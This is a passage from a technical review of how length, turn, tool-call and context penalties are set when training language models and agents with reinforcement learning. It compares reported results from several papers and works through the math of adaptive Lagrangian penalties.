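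The team chose 0.33 by running a short calibration at the start of training to find the largest $\alpha$ at which a typical good answer would almost never get a negative advantage. For chat models, which a reward model scores on a continuous scale, the team used 0.00133, about 250 times smaller. Since the coefficients differed this much between two kinds of single answer, a developer training an agent can't simply copy 0.33, but the same calibration could work with turns in place of tokens.

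*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that subtracting a length penalty from the reward made answers shrink quickly and task reward fall at every weight tested. The paper also tests two sizes of Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 87.2% without a penalty, 76.0% with a coefficient of 0.01, and 60.5% with a coefficient of 0.2. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, all three runs scored about 41%.

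Even a penalty of 0.01 can matter next to a reward of 1, because the team used standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards in each group. When every answer in a group is correct, as is common on easier problems, this division magnifies small penalties. The penalty formula also divides by the spread of lengths in the group, which adds to the effect when answers are similar in length. Arora and Zanette's main experiments avoided GRPO's division, so these results don't show how well their method works.

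### Is the penalty or the training method to blame?

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), from the NVIDIA group that later developed GDPO, argue that accuracy falls because of poor optimization, not because the penalty is crude. Under their very simple penalty, any answer longer than 4,000 tokens scores zero. They kept this penalty fixed and changed how training used the scores, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem.

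With standard GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers became shorter. Liu and colleagues then made three changes:

- They divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. This raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points at a similar length.
- They loosened the clipping rule for tokens whose probability was rising. The old rule often cancelled updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning.
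- Like the *DAPO* team, they discarded and replaced groups in which all the answers got the same score.

The final model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.4% for the original. Its average answer length across five tests fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens.

Discarding uniform groups also changed how much of the limit the model used. Early in training, nearly half of the groups contained only zero rewards, mostly because every answer was too long. Without this filter, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, whereas with it they shortened quickly and then grew back towards the limit. If agents behave similarly, one trained without the filter and with a 60-turn limit might learn to stop well before turn 60 even when more turns would help.

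Liu and colleagues also tested their recipe with three other length penalties, keeping the 4,000-token target. Some penalties gave longer, more accurate answers and others shorter, less accurate ones, but none was better on both length and accuracy. This supports their view that the exact form of the penalty matters less once the training method is sound.

The paper's theoretical explanation is weaker. It is that cutting off answers makes rewards vary more, which makes GRPO's advantages more biased. But the proof assumes that the average of 1 divided by the standard deviation grows with the noise, when it shrinks. The measured improvement doesn't depend on this proof.

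The two sweeps above are harder to reconcile with the claim, because accuracy changed widely even though the training method stayed fixed. On AIME 2024, it varied by 28 percentage points across the values in ExpThink and by 10 points across the values of $\alpha$ in GR³. ExpThink builds on DAPO, which already has the looser clipping rule, so that problem can't explain its collapse at zero credit. Changing the training method in ExpThink also mattered, but less than changing the size of the penalty. With the credit kept at 0.5, switching to GRPO's usual division raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 6.6 points and lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 4.8.

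The threshold probably explains much of the difference. Both DLER and the harshest version of ExpThink give no reward for a correct answer that is too long. DLER's limit stays at 4,000 tokens, whereas ExpThink's shrinks with each new record. Losing the entire reward can be tolerable when the limit leaves enough room to solve the task.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues compare their model with the one they started from, not with a model that had the same training and no limit. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* retested the published DLER models alongside models that the GR³ team had trained with GRPO and no length penalty:

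| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 30.0% | 83.9% |
| 1.5B, DLER | 34.3% | 87.2% |
| 1.5B, GRPO with no length penalty | 39.6% | 85.6% |
| 7B, original | 52.4% | 92.1% |
| 7B, DLER | 49.5% | 93.2% |
| 7B, GRPO with no length penalty | 57.1% | 92.1% |

The DLER models lost no accuracy on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, they scored 5 to 8 points lower than models trained without a penalty, and the larger one scored lower than it had before training. The amount of training also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. In a separate run, the GR³ team applied a plain 4,000-token cut-off to a model of the smaller size. It scored 32.5% on AIME 2024, less than two points below DLER, so DLER's improved recipe may add less than the original experiments suggest.

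DLER also lowered a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 66.4% to 63.5%, even with a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data. They restored the score by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model. But the merged model's answers on that test also grew from 3,867 tokens to 5,013, so some of the recovery may come from longer reasoning.

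The evidence suggests that better optimization can prevent much of the damage from a fixed limit that is long enough, but the size of the penalty still matters. The lost accuracy on long answers also matters less if the limit is enforced in deployment. With a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens, the DLER models solved more problems than the original models and the other models in the comparison that were trained to give shorter answers.

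Two of DLER's three changes, to the division and to the handling of uniform groups, address problems that also arise with agents, but Liu and colleagues tested DLER only on single answers.

### Charges for searches and tool calls

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, tried three sizes of penalty on an agent. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most four turns. They used PPO, a training method that estimates expected rewards with a second model instead of comparing a group of rollouts. A correct final answer earned 1. A judge model also scored each search turn, giving 0.1 for the right format and 0.3 for useful information. It then subtracted a coefficient multiplied by the number of searches so far, so the penalty grew with each search.

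The table shows the resulting score for a correctly formatted search that finds something useful.

| Search | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Second | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Third | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

Wei and colleagues found that a penalty coefficient of 0.1 gave the highest and steadiest accuracy during training. Accuracy was lower at 0.3. With no penalty, the number of turns became erratic and sometimes excessive. They present these results only as curves.

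The formula helps explain both failures. With a coefficient of 0.3, even a useful second search has a net reward of −0.2, so it raises the expected total only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. With a coefficient of 0, three useful searches earn 1.2, more than a correct answer does, and a useless search still earns 0.1 for its format. The coefficient of 0.1 may therefore have helped mainly by offsetting a bonus for searching. The experiment doesn't show that an agent rewarded only for correct answers would benefit from the same penalty.

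The same caution applies to *Synthesize and Reward*, whose penalty for excess tool calls also offsets a reward that favors extra calls. Removing the penalty lowered the overall score on three benchmarks by about 9 points.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tests a charge for tool calls without such a bonus. A correct answer earns 1, minus 0.05 for each tool call, and a wrong answer earns −1. With at most 16 charged calls, a correct answer always earns at least 0.2, well above a wrong one. During training, the charge cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average number of tool turns from 6.83 to 2.77. In evaluation, the average fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for that model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model, with no reported loss of accuracy.

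Those models could safely drop many tool calls because they could often work out or recall the answers themselves. A coding agent can't recall the contents of a repository it has never seen, and the same penalty could discourage it from opening a file it needs.

Too large a penalty can also teach the agent to stop using tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may do this before the agent has learned when tools help. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model's tool calls collapsed towards zero under OTC-PO, an earlier method that rewards both correctness and economical tool use. CARE-PO instead sets a reference number of calls for each task before training and penalizes calls relative to that number.

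CARE-PO also varies the penalty with the level of effort requested, so developers can run one model in a mode that uses fewer calls or in a more capable mode. The team tested both modes at three model sizes on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. In five of the six cases, the agent solved more tasks with fewer calls than the original model. In the sixth, it solved as many with 58.6% fewer calls. Over half of the reduction in calls came from attempts in which the original model had used every call it was allowed, and almost all of those attempts had failed.

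Savings were harder to achieve on other questions, most of which needed information from two sources. The 9-billion-parameter model, which had cut its calls the most, lost accuracy in both modes. The other two sizes showed no significant loss. A penalty that mostly prevents hopeless attempts on some tasks can prevent necessary searches on others.

Penalizing only repetition avoids some of this conflict. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares no penalty with a penalty of 1/40 each time the agent receives an observation it has already seen. In one household task that involved cooling a mug, the unpenalized agent kept trying to go where it already was, got the reply "Nothing happens" on 31 of its 50 steps, and failed. The penalized agent finished in eight steps. It also received fewer repeated observations across all the test episodes. The experiment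 tested only one nonzero penalty, so it can't show when such a penalty becomes too large. The penalty could also discourage useful repetition, such as when a coding agent reruns a test and gets the same output.

The average reward can be misleading when the penalty varies. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) tested a dialogue model under many combinations of penalties, including a per-word penalty. Training raised the average reward under every combination. But the reward includes the penalties, so the model could have increased it by writing less, without giving better answers.

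### Penalties on individual turns of a coding agent

In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the bug-fixing example. They trained two coding agents, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks from R2E-Gym. A patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The agent makes one attempt per task in each round, and training compares the result with a running estimate of how often the agent solves that task.

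A turn receives a penalty of 0.5 for a tool error and another 0.5 for a message of more than 2,048 tokens, although a cap on the rollout's total can reduce the length penalty. Training adds the two penalties, limits the sum to 0.25, and subtracts the result from the advantage of every token the agent wrote in that turn. A tool error therefore lowers each token's advantage by 0.25, and raising its nominal penalty from 0.5 to 1 would not change that.

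Even a penalty of 0.25 can outweigh a success on an easy task. If the agent solves a task 80% of the time, a success has an advantage of about 0.2 before rescaling, so a turn with a tool error ends up at about −0.05 and training discourages it. If the agent solves the task only 30% of the time, the same turn keeps an advantage of about 0.45, so training still encourages it.

Ruan and colleagues removed each penalty separately and then both together, but did not try other sizes. They plot the results as curves of success on the training tasks and do not give figures for how much the penalties contributed. The full recipe did better than two simpler baselines late in training, but it also changed the clipping and the advantage calculation, and the comparison uses selected runs.

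Several runs with Adam, a standard rule for updating a model's weights, declined during training. The full recipe, which uses Muon instead, kept improving. This fits the argument in *DLER* that the training method matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the penalties. The length penalty applies to long messages rather than to the number of turns, so an agent could avoid it by spreading the same work over more turns.

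## Can training set the size of the penalty itself?

A developer can choose how often overruns are acceptable and let training adjust the penalty, raising it while the agent overruns too often and lowering it once overruns are rare enough. A target such as 5% of rollouts is easier to choose well than a penalty such as 0.3, because the penalty's effect depends on the rest of the reward. In tests on single long answers, an adjusted penalty usually did better than a fixed one, but adjusting the penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the target. Another approach scales the penalty by how often the model solves each task.

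### A price that follows the overrun rate

Let *R* be the task reward, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $\delta$ be the share of rollouts that may overrun. The aim is then

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{overrun}) \le \delta$$

GRPO needs a single score for each rollout, so it can't use the condition in this form. The usual solution is a Lagrangian, which moves the condition into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

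$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\bigl(P(\text{overrun}) - \delta\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{overrun}\}\bigr] + \lambda\delta$$

The second form works because the probability of an overrun is the average of an indicator that equals 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise. The final term, $\lambda\delta$, doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. For any given $\lambda$, the agent therefore trains on its task reward minus a flat penalty of $\lambda$ per overrun. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same connection in reverse in *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model*, where fixed penalties for extra samples act as fixed multipliers in a problem with a limited budget.

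The difference from a fixed penalty is that $\lambda$ changes after every batch. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of rollouts in the batch that overran and $\beta$ is a step size, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \beta(\hat{p} - \delta)\bigr)$$

The multiplier acts as a price for overrunning. Suppose the price starts at 0.30, the target is 5% and the step size is 0.2.

| Batch | Rollouts that overran | Change in price | New price |
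|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.05) = +0.070 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.05) = +0.040 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.2 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.006 | 0.404 |

If the penalty settles at a positive value, the overrun rate must equal the target, because otherwise the penalty would still be changing. If it settles at zero, the agent is meeting the target without a penalty.

The penalty can rise much faster than it can fall. With a target overrun rate of 5%, a batch with no overruns is 5 percentage points below the target, while a batch in which every rollout overruns is 95 points above it. The largest possible increase is therefore 19 times the largest possible decrease.

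Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of a penalty set by training, just as it does for a fixed penalty, in groups where every rollout succeeds. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in groups with both successes and failures, changing one multiplier also changes the weight of the task reward and the other constraints. Its method normalizes each term separately, as GDPO does, and then applies the multipliers. This made training more stable in a gridworld, a driving simulation and mathematics problems, but none of these tests involved a limit on an agent's turns.

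### Average length and the frequency of overruns

Many constrained methods limit the average length of an attempt instead of the probability of an overrun. Suppose the limit is 60 turns and the agent makes ten attempts, six of 40 turns and four of 90. The average is 60, so the attempts satisfy a constraint on the average and the penalty weight does not change. Yet 40% of the attempts overran, and under a constraint of at most 5% overruns, the penalty weight would rise sharply.

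A constraint on the probability of exceeding the limit has the opposite weakness, since it treats an attempt of 61 turns the same as one of 600. A constraint on the average suits a developer who cares about the total compute bill, because short attempts offset long ones. If the harness will stop the deployed agent at turn 60, the probability matters more, because a user whose attempt is stopped doesn't benefit when someone else's finishes early.

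A similar problem arises when one agent trains under several budgets. Suppose half the rollouts have a budget of 20 turns, half have 80, and a single constraint allows 10% of all rollouts to overrun. An agent that overruns 18% of the time with 20 turns and 2% with 80 meets the constraint exactly, but a user who sets a 20-turn budget sees nearly twice the intended overrun rate. Training may well lead to this pattern, because extra turns are likely to produce more successes when the budget is small.

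Lamb and colleagues therefore set a separate constraint for each budget. Within one budget, the agent can still meet the constraint while overrunning on most of the hard tasks, if it rarely overruns on the easy ones. Preventing that would require a constraint for each type of task and enough rollouts of each type to estimate its overrun rate.

### LACONIC's limit on average length

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, constrain the average length of single answers to mathematics problems, not of agent rollouts. If *L* is an answer's length and *B* the token budget, the reward is

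$$r - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\, 0\right)$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The price then depends on the average length $\bar{L}$ in the batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{L}}{B} - 1\right),\; 0,\; \Lambda\right)$$

The Lagrangian lacks the reward's floor at zero, so it gives an answer below the budget a bonus for every token saved. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model without the floor and with a budget of 550 tokens, its answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens and its accuracy during training dropped from 40% to 8%. The penalty weight fell once the answers were so short, and the model later recovered, but a developer who stopped training before the recovery would have been left with a useless model.

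The ceiling $\Lambda$ on the penalty weight keeps correct answers from scoring below short wrong ones, which score zero. Training limited answers to about 4,000 tokens. With a budget of 1,000, a correct answer of that length exceeds the budget by about 3,000 tokens, three times the budget, so a weight above one third would push its score below zero. In general, the ceiling is $B/(L_{\max} - B)$, where $B$ is the budget and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum answer length.

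The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over four mathematics tests. Liu and colleagues changed only the budget between the last four runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO with no length penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Budget of 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
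| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Tightening the budget made answers shorter and somewhat less accurate, and it required no retuning. The original model is a better baseline than the GRPO run, because that run was also trained with the 4,000-token cut-off and lost accuracy.

Average answer length stayed near the budget in training but exceeded it in the tests in every run. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, answers averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH but 3,976 on the harder AIME problems. Answers in the tests could also run to 32,000 tokens. A constraint on the average applies only to the mix of problems used in training, so a developer whose users bring harder tasks should expect the average to exceed the budget.

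To test whether adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ helps, Liu and colleagues also trained with three fixed values at the 1,000-token budget. A fixed weight of 0.05 gave answers of 1,528 tokens and 41.5% accuracy, while the adjusted weight gave answers of similar length (1,643 tokens) and 47.1% accuracy. The smaller fixed weights, 0.01 and 0.001, gave longer answers than the adjusted weight and slightly lower accuracy. This is good evidence for adjusting the weight, though a finer search might have found a better fixed value.

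In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison, also on single answers, and found a less consistent benefit. Each run with an adjusted penalty started with the same penalty as the fixed-penalty run it was compared with.

| Model and target length | Fixed price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 31.5% (6,635 tokens) | 33.9% (5,873 tokens) |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 73.5% (15,953 tokens) | 74.6% (14,428 tokens) |
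| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 69.9% (12,072 tokens) | 70.1% (12,042 tokens) |

At the tightest target for the larger model, adjusting the penalty during training made almost no difference, and both versions scored more than 5 points below the original model's 75.5%. The starting penalty may already have suited that target.

*LACONIC* also gives a theoretical guarantee, but it is too loose to be much use here. It bounds the reward lost because of the floor at zero by $B/L_{\max}$. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the bound allows a loss of up to half a point of reward per problem, or 50 percentage points of accuracy. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible model for each penalty weight and that the ceiling on the weight is high enough to enforce the budget.

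### One price for each budget

Lamb and colleagues apply the probability constraint to agents that work over many turns. They train each agent on six budgets and give each budget *b* its own multiplier $\lambda_b$, so the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \sum_b \lambda_b\bigl(P(\text{overrun} \mid b) - \delta\bigr)$$

To turn the sum into a penalty on individual rollouts, they account for how often each budget comes up. If training draws budget *b* with probability $q_b$, then

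$$\sum_b \lambda_b\,P(\text{overrun} \mid b) = \sum_b q_b\,\frac{\lambda_b}{q_b}\,P(\text{overrun} \mid b) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Lambda_b\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{overrun}\}\bigr], \qquad \Lambda_b = \frac{\lambda_b}{q_b}$$

With six equally likely budgets, the price $\Lambda_b$ that a rollout pays is six times the multiplier. Dropping the constant term leaves the reward they call Rate:

$$R_{\text{Rate}} = R - \Lambda_b\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{overrun}\}$$

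Rate charges the same price for any overrun, so it has no effect in a group where every rollout overruns. The other reward, Dual, therefore adds a penalty for the size of the overrun. If *C* is the amount the agent used, in turns, tokens or tool calls, then

$$R_{\text{Dual}} = R - \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{C}{b} - 1,\, 0,\, 1\right) - \Lambda_b\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{overrun}\}$$

Suppose the budget is 20 turns, the penalty for exceeding it is 0.3, and the agent solves the task. Under Rate, the agent scores 0.7 whether it took 25 turns or 40. Under Dual, it scores 0.575 after 25 turns and 0.2 after 40. The penalty controls how often the agent exceeds the budget, while Dual's added term gives it a reason to keep the overrun small. Dual generally did better than Rate in the paper's experiments.

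Separate penalty weights for each budget matter because the same agent can easily stay within one budget and almost always exceed another. Lamb and colleagues chose the budgets from the resource use of an agent trained on task reward alone. For the 9-billion-parameter model, that agent exceeded the tightest turn budget, 10 turns, about 99% of the time and the loosest, 29 turns, about 10% of the time. Their target rate was 5%, and their step size for updating the weights was 0.06. If the agent kept exceeding the budgets at the same rates, the weight for the 10-turn budget would reach 1 after 18 updates, while the weight for the 29-turn budget would be only about 0.05.

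Rate caps the lateness penalty at 1 so that a late success never scores below a timely failure. Dual caps it at 0.5 because its other penalty can subtract another 0.5.

The cap also removes any guarantee of reaching the target. If the agent still overruns 30% of the time when the penalty weight reaches its cap of 1, the weight can't rise further and the overruns can continue. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a strict limit still needs a cut-off at deployment. Even so, the cap is sensible. When a budget is too tight for most tasks, an agent can meet a 5% target only by abandoning nearly all of them, and an uncapped weight would eventually make that the best policy.

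The method adds almost no computation, since it updates only six extra numbers during training and needs no extra rollouts. However, Lamb and colleagues also drop some of the rollout segments with negative advantages, so that these make up at most a quarter of each batch. Overrun penalties work largely through negative advantages, so dropping these segments may make the penalty weaker in practice than the formula implies.

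### When the price lags behind the agent

The developer no longer chooses the penalty but still has to choose the target rate, the step size and any cap. *LACONIC* reports similar results with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01, but only for one kind of problem and one budget.

A small step size makes the penalty slow to adjust. In the 9-billion-parameter runs, the penalty could fall by at most 0.003 per update, and training lasted 120 updates. If a penalty rose to 1 early on and the agent then stopped exceeding the limit, the penalty would still be at least 0.64 at the end. An agent facing a penalty that high may submit doubtful work early when it could safely have continued.

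A larger step size makes the penalty more sensitive to chance. Each update for the 9-billion-parameter model used only eight groups of eight rollouts, spread over six budgets. If a budget appears in only one group, its measured overrun rate can change only in steps of 12.5%, so it can't match the 5% target. Lamb and colleagues don't average the rate over several batches, so the small step has to smooth out this noise.

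Even with accurate measurements, the penalty and the agent's behavior can oscillate. The penalty keeps rising until the agent meets the target, and by then it may be too high. The agent becomes overcautious, the penalty falls, and the overruns return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a serious drawback of an otherwise simple method.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel addressed the slow response of learned penalty weights in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), which predates language-model agents. They compare the usual penalty weight to a running total of past violations, which explains why it reacts late. They add one term that responds immediately to the current violation and another that responds when violations are increasing. These terms speed up the response and reduce overshooting.

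*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running total grows fastest when the constraint is tight and the starting policy breaks it badly. To limit this growth, it uses a weighted average in which old violations gradually fade. An agent that begins training with a 10-turn budget is in a similar situation, but Lamb and colleagues rely on the cap instead.

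Because the constraint holds only on average, developers also need to test the finished agent. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) did this for a small controller that decides how much computation a language-model agent spends on selecting which earlier text to attend to. They adjusted the penalty on computation more slowly than the controller, then tested every saved version on unseen tasks, with a fixed schedule as a fallback if none met the budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the chosen controller used 52.4% of the full amount of computation, slightly above its 50% budget but within the 53% they had decided to allow.

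### Penalties scaled by difficulty

It is hard to set one penalty for every task because tasks need different amounts of work. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) makes this argument for single answers. A fixed penalty per token can outweigh the reward for a long correct solution to a hard problem, while a penalty small enough for hard problems leaves a lot of padding in answers to easy ones. Some methods therefore scale the penalty by the share of rollouts in a group that solve the task. Unlike a multiplier, this scaling isn't adjusted to reach a particular overrun rate.

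*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) takes this approach with single answers, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies it to a penalty that starts shortly before the maximum length. An overlong correct answer receives a quarter of the full penalty if two of eight answers are correct, and the full penalty if all eight are.

*Apriel-Reasoner*, however, always applies the full penalty to wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, the shorter ones are still penalized less, so the scaling protects long reasoning on hard problems only when that reasoning reaches a correct answer.

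Another option is to adjust the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method by Su and Cardie that does this.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, applied difficulty scaling to an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent had between one and five searches in training and could not search again once they were used up. Overruns were therefore impossible, and the reward instead gave a bonus for unused searches. For a correct answer that used *n* of *B* searches, the bonus before weighting is

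$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{B - n}{B}\left(1 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min} + \xi}\right)$$

Here $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the fewest and most searches used by any correct rollout in the group, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A wrong answer gets no bonus. The weight on the bonus is

$$\gamma_q = \gamma_{\max} \times \frac{\text{correct rollouts}}{\text{all rollouts in the group}}$$

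The full reward adds $\gamma_q R_{\text{tool}}$ to terms for accuracy, format and length. Suppose the budget is five searches and the correct rollouts used between one and three. A correct rollout with one search has $R_{\text{tool}} = 0.8$, and one with three searches has almost 0. The largest bonus is $0.2\,\gamma_{\max}$ if two of eight rollouts were correct, and $0.6\,\gamma_{\max}$ if six were. The reward for saving searches is therefore smaller on questions the agent rarely gets right.

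For the first 100 training steps, the agent saw a count of its remaining searches in every turn. After that, it saw only the total budget. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a budget of five searches, it answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, accuracy kept rising, to about 42%, when the agent was allowed eight searches, which was more than it was allowed in training.

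To isolate the effect of the penalty weight, Sun and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model at several fixed values of that weight and tested it on questions that need several facts to answer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Weight on the efficiency bonus | Accuracy | Correct answers per search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by difficulty | 37.5% | 0.342 | 1.10 |
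| Fixed at the maximum | 35.4% | 0.328 | 1.08 |
| Fixed at half the maximum | 36.6% | 0.334 | 1.10 |
| No bonus | 34.8% | 0.226 | 1.54 |

Most of the reduction in searches came from having any bonus. Scaling the bonus added 0.9 percentage points of accuracy over the better fixed weight, with about the same number of searches. The maximum fixed weight lowered both accuracy and search productivity, although Sun and colleagues write that it made searches more productive at the expense of accuracy.

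The comparison also does not show whether scaling by difficulty caused the improvement. The scaled weight equals the maximum multiplied by the group's accuracy, so if accuracy in training was close to the 37.5% in the test, the average weight was about 0.4 times the maximum. A fixed weight of that size might have done just as well.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the bonus made the agent stop searching too early. The agent with the scaled bonus missed 77 questions that the agent without the bonus answered correctly, but it had searches left in only 41 of those cases. It correctly answered 417 questions that the agent without the bonus missed.

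## How is running out of context handled differently from running out of turns?

An agent uses one turn for each action, but it can't control how much context that turn takes up, because most of the text comes from tools, users or other agents. A penalty for overflow can therefore punish an agent for opening a web page whose length it couldn't have known. Unlike turns, context can be freed up during a rollout if developers delete or condense old text. In experiments this often raised accuracy, but it usually led to more turns, and the agent sometimes lost information it still needed.

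### Where the tokens come from

In *Beyond Turn Limits*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Tool replies were typically 5 to 10 times as long as the agent's own messages, so a 32K context filled up after 10 to 15 turns. Even with 128K, most of the failures they examined occurred when the context ran out. The model had often detected that it had not found the answer and was still trying to search.

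An agent can partly control how long the replies are. It can print only the first fifty lines of a log or open one page instead of five, and a penalty can teach it to do so. But it learns a reply's length only once the text is in its context, and a command that returns a few lines in one repository can return enough to use up the context in another. A cap on the agent's own messages, like the one for the mathematics tutor, doesn't limit the replies.

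Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give enough figures to work out where an overflow occurs. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to haggle with GPT-4.1 over the price of an item. Each side has a private limit, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. The instructions take about 2,500 tokens, and each round adds about 1,100:

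| Text added in each round | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Update on the negotiation | 500 |
| The agent's own response | 300 |
| Results of its tool calls | 100 |
| Feedback from the environment | 200 |

After *n* rounds, the context holds about $2{,}500 + 1{,}100\,n$ tokens. The model has a 16K window, but training stops a negotiation at 13,312 tokens. Nine rounds fit within that limit at 12,400 tokens, but a tenth brings the total to 13,500 and exceeds it. By the end of the ninth round, the agent has written only 2,700 tokens, or 22% of the context.

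If the agent halved the length of its responses, eleven rounds would fit. If the other side's messages added 300 tokens to each round, only seven would fit, even though the agent had done nothing differently.

### Zero reward for an overflowing negotiation

When a negotiation exceeds the context limit, Bergemann and colleagues have the harness write a synthetic response in which the agent quits, so the negotiation ends without a deal and the rollout scores 0. About 3.2% of rollouts exceeded the limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the agent learned to finish in fewer rounds.

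They kept these rollouts because discarding them would skew the training data. The context grows with every round, so the negotiations that overflow are the longest ones. Without them, the agent would learn mostly from short negotiations and get little practice at late rounds. Holding out for a better price would also look safer than it is, because training would include only cases where the other side gave in before the context ran out.

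The zero is a larger penalty than it seems. Rewards range from 0 to 2.5, with up to 1.5 for valid tool calls and consistent bargaining and up to 1 for the agent's share of the available gain. An agent that decides to quit can still earn 1.5, but it earns nothing if the harness writes the quit. Suppose seven rollouts in a group score 1.8 and the eighth overflows. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the overflow an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. Bergemann and colleagues write that the overflow's advantage is near zero because a reward of 0 is close to the group mean. That might be true early in training, but it can't be once most rollouts earn the points for valid calls.

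GRPO needs a probability for every token it trains on, but the model didn't generate the synthetic quit, so the team inserted a filler token with a made-up probability. They first used the double quotation mark. Because the advantage was negative, training made quotation marks less likely after long contexts, although the agent needs them to write tool calls. The team then switched to the padding token, which the model practically never generates, so making it less likely has little effect on the agent's output.

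According to their formula, the whole gradient of an overflowing rollout comes from the filler. If so, the method amounts to masking the rollout while still counting its zero reward in the group mean, as Zeng and colleagues did for video questions. Excluding the filler from the loss, as is done with text from the environment, would have the same effect without depending on the choice of filler token.

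It is unclear how much the zero reward contributed to the shorter negotiations, because the team tested no alternative and the rest of the reward also favors closing a deal. The part of the reward based on the agent's share of the gain is zero whether the agent walks away or accepts a losing price. Before reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model captured 40.8% of the available gain when it bought from GPT-4.1. Afterwards it reached deals more often but captured 20.4%.

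### Context-Folding: penalties before the context is full

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, give the agent two extra tools for managing its context. A rollout proceeds as follows:

1. The agent plans in a main thread. When it reaches a sub-task that will produce a lot of text, such as finding a function in a repository, it calls the first tool to open a branch and writes instructions for the sub-task.
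2. In the branch, the agent searches, reads and runs commands as usual. It can't open further branches from there.
3. When it has finished the sub-task, it calls the second tool with a short message about the outcome.
4. The harness removes everything the agent did in the branch from the context, keeps the message, and returns the agent to the main thread.

The context limit is 32,768 tokens and the agent may open ten branches, so it can process up to 327,680 tokens in total.

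With only a reward for solving the task, the agent used these tools badly. It ran commands with long outputs in the main thread, and it often stayed in a branch after finishing the sub-task. Sun and colleagues therefore added three penalties, each of which applies to particular tokens:

- −1 for the agent's tokens in the main thread once that thread exceeds half the context limit, except in turns that open a branch
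- −0.2 for all its tokens in a branch that strayed from its sub-task, as judged by a second model from the branch's instructions and final message
- −1 for its tokens in a turn with a failed tool call

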